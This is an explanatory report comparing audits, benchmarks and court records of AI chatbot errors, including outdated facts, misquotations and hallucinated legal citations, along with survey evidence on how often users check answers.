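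Many of the factual errors were out-of-date information. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that he was the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% also had significant problems with it. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere and reworded a third, changing a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

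The error rate varied widely with the type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Users can often tell in advance which type of question they are asking, so the rate for each type is a more practical guide to what needs checking than the overall rate.

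The broadcasters' journalists were well placed to notice a misquotation from their own website, but they were not neutral judges. Their employers compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the report calls for publishers to have more control over how assistants use their content. The instruction to use one broadcaster's material may also have made sourcing harder than in ordinary use.

The BBC had run a smaller audit in December 2024. Between that round and the later one, the share of assistants' answers in the BBC's own samples with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell only from 31% to 25%, a difference that could be due to chance with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate how much the products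 improved.

These results are now old. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash. The EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

A Polish repeat found a similar overall rate of problems, but its results for individual assistants differed much more from the earlier ones. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that the readership research company Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa asked each of three assistants 60 questions and found a significant problem in 46% of the answers.

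| Answers with a significant problem | EBU and BBC | Polish repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 57% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 55% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 25% |
| These three together | 47% | 46% |

The close match between 45% and 46% means little, because Gemini did much better in the Polish test and ChatGPT much worse, and the two differences happened to cancel out. With only 60 answers per assistant, each Polish figure could also be off by 12 or 13 points. The two audits seem to have treated missing sources differently as well. Markowska's table lists Gemini as having "no sources" and apparently leaves it out of the 27% average for sourcing problems, which matches the average for ChatGPT and Perplexity alone. The EBU would have counted an answer without sources as a failure. The Polish test still supports the broad finding that such problems were common in another language and with other questions.

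### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether chatbots' answers change over time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. Their errors often occurred because a rule or figure had changed. They also sometimes presented a rule from one UK nation as if it applied across the UK.

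The Turkish news outlet TRT Haber names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and describes some of the errors. On 15 September, DeepSeek said Keir Starmer was prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Some answers from Gemini and Claude gave a weekly asylum support rate of £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025.

Another error was harder to spot. On 4 August, Gemini was asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, and it answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. Both figures were real and the subtraction was right, but the result included the people who arrived on 1 August. A reader who looked up the two figures and repeated the subtraction would have confirmed the wrong answer, because catching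 the error required the official total for January to June.

Chris Morris, who runs Full Fact, told reporters that the chatbots sounded equally confident whether an answer was right or out of date. Asking the same question again would have exposed some of the errors. Several models said on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but said 2022 on other days. Repeating the question, like the semantic entropy method, cannot expose an outdated figure that a chatbot gives every time.

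In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims that were spreading online at the time and counted 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the models it asked accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken aeroplane window as real. Some chatbots gave the right answer a few days later, often citing an article by Full Fact. Web search helped them only after a person had checked the claim and published the result, so people who asked when a claim first spread were the most likely to get a wrong answer.

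The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, ran a much larger audit and was more critical of the models. It generated more than 22,000 questions about public services, such as how to apply for a welfare benefit, and compared the models' answers with those on the government's website. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports the institute's conclusion that popular models cannot provide reliable information on health, taxes and benefits. This need not conflict with Full Fact's finding that many answers were right, because a chatbot that is right 19 times out of 20 may still be too unreliable for someone claiming a benefit.

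### Legal research tools since the Stanford audit

In the best-known audit of professional products, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cited that range in June 2026. But the tests date from 2024 and the vendors have changed their products since, so the range is not an estimate for today's tools.

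When *HalluHard* put legal questions, mostly from the same study, to general models with web search, about a third of the sampled claims failed. This is considerably worse than Stanford's similar upper figure, because *HalluHard* counted individual claims, whereas Magesh and colleagues judged whole answers. If an answer makes five claims and each independently has a one-in-three chance of failing, about 87% of such answers would contain at least one failure. The true share would be lower because failures cluster in practice, and *HalluHard* also graded more strictly. The comparison suggests that general chatbots with search had not overtaken the specialised tools of 2024, but it doesn't show how good those tools are now.

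The law students who used Vincent AI left very few hallucinations in their work, but they may have found and removed others by checking. Court records show that specialised tools still contribute to errors, but not how often. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes a case from April 2026 in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The federal appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

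### Why audits and benchmarks disagree

OpenAI reported a major error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses, while the broadcasters' journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers. Part of the gap comes from the products, since OpenAI tested a newer model with extended reasoning and the broadcasters tested free assistants from mid-2025. OpenAI also used an AI system to grade the responses, while the broadcasters used journalists who knew the stories.

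The choice of questions probably matters as much. SimpleQA and similar tests use questions whose answers do not change, so that the answer key stays valid. This excludes outdated answers, an error that the broadcasters and Full Fact found repeatedly. A model could answer every question on such a benchmark correctly and still name last year's prime minister as the current one. Benchmarks with deliberately hard questions, such as *HalluHard*, err in the opposite direction, producing far higher error rates than Full Fact's simpler questions would.

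Audits and benchmarks also differ on abstention. AA-Omniscience's prompt encourages models to admit ignorance, but ordinary users rarely do this in their prompts. In the broadcasters' audit, the assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, about 0.5%. The EBU also cites research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that the share of questions chatbots declined fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they began to search the web. A benchmark score that depends on frequent abstention may reflect behaviour that most users never see.

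Rankings can change for similar reasons. Gemini came last in the broadcasters' audit because of its sourcing, though it was about as accurate as its rivals. A benchmark that grades only short factual answers would not have detected this weakness.

### Counting false citations in court

The largest public record of errors that people accepted comes from the courts. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists legal decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods in documents before a court. It includes cases in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It is not meant to cover every false citation or every use of AI.

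eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives the totals for June and December 2025, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives the one for June 2026, and Vaquill AI gives the latest.

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
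| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Charlotin's database grew almost twice as fast in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, and since then it has grown steadily by about five cases a day. The problem may have stopped accelerating, or Charlotin and the people who send him cases may not be able to process more than that.

Vaquill AI counts 1,492 of the cases as coming from the United States, with 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in just over nine months of 2026. Some entries record a warning rather than a punishment, and the database marks only 116 of the 587 as having led to a professional sanction. Charlotin and Vaquill AI both have a commercial interest in the subject, since Charlotin offers a paid tool that checks references and Vaquill AI sells access to the kind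 of legal texts that lawyers check citations against.

A growing count does not show that AI tools make errors more often. Let $N$ be the number of filings that people prepare with AI, $e$ the share that contain a false citation when they reach the court, $d$ the chance that a court notices the citation and discusses it in writing, and $r$ the chance that the decision enters the database. Then, on average,

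$$\text{cases listed}=N\times e\times d\times r ,$$

and only the product is known. With 100,000 filings, a false citation in 2% of them, and a 10% chance that an affected filing is both noticed and recorded, the database gains 200 cases. If AI use then grows to 400,000 filings while the share with a false citation falls to 1%, it gains 400. The count doubles although the error rate has halved. Judges who have learnt to look for false citations would also raise the count without any change in the filings.

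Counts of British cases vary widely depending on who compiles them. Charlotin's database had 59 in June 2026, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. In October, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 by including suspected cases. According to GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами*, *The Guardian* found at least 25 from 2026 alone in England and Wales, searching for them itself because the authorities publish no statistics.

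The database can't be used to rank the tools either, although the AFP report says the data suggest that specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots. Vaquill AI found that 466 of the 587 entries for American lawyers list the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". Among the entries that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. If far more lawyers use ChatGPT than use those products, ChatGPT could even be causing fewer false citations per user.

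The mix of errors in the database probably reflects what is easy to catch. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors by the legal forms company LawDistrict. Invented cases made up 53% of them, misdescribed real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. In *HalluHard*, when models with web search made errors on research questions, they mostly cited real sources for claims those sources did not contain. People using chatbots without search may partly explain the difference. But misdescribed cases are also harder to catch than invented ones, so court records probably understate content errors. A lawyer who used those records to decide what to check would put too much time into confirming that cases exist.

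Measuring how common false references are would require a random sample. A court could check every citation in 1,000 randomly chosen recent filings, and a conference could do the same with the reference lists of the papers it accepts. Even a small random sample would give an estimate of the rate, which a list of reported cases cannot.

### The check that a lawyer skipped

A Louisiana case shows that false quotations can end up in a court filing even after someone has caught some in a draft. According to an AFP report in The Straits Times, a lawyer used Claude to write a motion asking a federal court to exclude evidence from a personal injury case. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reviewing it.

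Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations in a lawyer's motion that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The judge still granted part of the motion, so some of its legal argument was sound despite the false quotations.

The clerk's check was real verification and worked at least in part, but the lawyer did not compare the final draft with the decisions it quoted. That comparison would have caught the seven quotations, whether the clerk had missed them in the first draft or Claude had introduced them while making its corrections. By asking Claude to make the corrections, the lawyer relied on the system that had made the errors, much like the consultants who asked GPT-4 to defend its own advice. He had also just seen proof that Claude invented quotations, so he had unusually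 good reason to check.

Vaquill AI describes *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in which lawyers removed invented cases from a filing but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up and found that it corrected nothing. The penalties and fees came to $110,204.38, the largest total in the database for an American case involving a lawyer.

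Judges' offices have made the same kind of mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court order that cited a nonexistent decision, included made-up parts of a statute and attributed statements to fictitious people. The court acknowledged that a clerk had used an AI tool and that the draft should never have entered the official record. In October 2026 an appeals court removed the judge from the case.

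In court, the opposing side has a strong incentive to look up every citation, and a judge can demand an explanation, but a consultancy's report has no such opponent. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) described how one of the world's largest accounting firms had published a report containing AI hallucinations. The article also included a warning from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking references, that false citations are increasing. GPTZero benefits from such warnings, but readers can confirm an individual example without trusting the company by looking for the source themselves.

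### What people say they check

Which errors get through depends on what users do with an answer, and most of the evidence on that comes from surveys. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The share of answers that users check this way is probably much lower, because people who say they click presumably don't do so every time.

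The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* seems to show even less checking. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 4% of respondents in 27 markets always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% from a search engine. The article presents this as evidence that almost nobody clicks through.

The 4% and 19% figures can't show that chatbot users check sources less than search users do, because the 4% is a share of all respondents, including those who never use chatbots. Only about 10% of respondents use a chatbot for news in a given week. If everyone in the 4% belonged to that group, about two in five weekly news users would often open sources. The real share is probably lower, since some of the people who click will use chatbots less than weekly or for other purposes. Almost everyone uses search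 engines, so 19% is roughly the share of search users who often click.

Opening a link is also an imperfect sign of checking, since some people click to read more and others check an answer by searching for it separately. A third of people who use chatbots for news say they use them to check whether a news source is reliable. They are checking with the chatbot itself, and a second answer from the same system isn't an independent check on the first.

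Surveys also find that users trust chatbots more than non-users do. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of people who don't. Which?, a British consumer organisation, surveyed 4,189 people in September 2025. Nearly half of those who used AI to search the web trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, and among frequent users the share was 65%, according to TechRound. The people who receive the most answers are therefore the least inclined to doubt them. These figures don't show that using a chatbot makes people less careful, because people who trust a tool are more likely to use it.

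Experience may not correct this, because people notice only some of the errors they encounter. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that one in nine daily users say they have never encountered a hallucination. Someone who asks five factual questions a day receives about 1,800 answers a year. At a 1% error rate, 18 of those would be wrong, so most people who say they have never encountered a false answer have probably accepted several. Many users do recognise that false answers are hard to spot. The EBU cites research in which only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true.

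Comparing two chatbots' answers is an easy check that doesn't require opening a source, and it would have exposed some of the errors in Full Fact's test. But Which? found that 37% of people who use ChatGPT to search for information use no other AI search tool. One in five AI users in the survey use these tools for medical matters, and one in eight for legal ones.

### What records of behaviour show

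Records of what people actually do are scarcer. The click rate of 22–28% in Kim and colleagues' experiment measures how often people clicked, so it isn't directly comparable to the share of ChatGPT users who say they click, although that figure is similar at one in four. Most participants in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment opened all the evidence, but they knew their task was to assess a claim. A person who asks a chatbot about a cancelled flight mostly wants to know what to do next.

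The *Financial Times* has reported a fall of 25% to 30% in visits from search engines, which the EBU cites as a sign that people read AI-generated answers instead of going to the source. The figure measures actual rather than self-reported behaviour, but it is weak evidence of whether people check AI answers. Many of the lost visitors would have come to read the news, not to check a claim, and the figure does not separate the effect of AI answers from other changes to search.

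The most direct record of skipped checks comes from the software company that asked its engineers to double their output. The share of code changes that no human reviewed nearly tripled. The company had shifted much of the reviewing to AI tools, so the increase was partly due to a management decision and not just individual carelessness.

Companies that run chatbots could produce a similar record, because they can log when a user opens a cited source or challenges an answer. To find out whether checking works, a company would also need to have experts grade a random sample of answers, then see whether users checked or challenged the wrong ones more often than the right ones. If they did, the company could look at what had made them suspicious.
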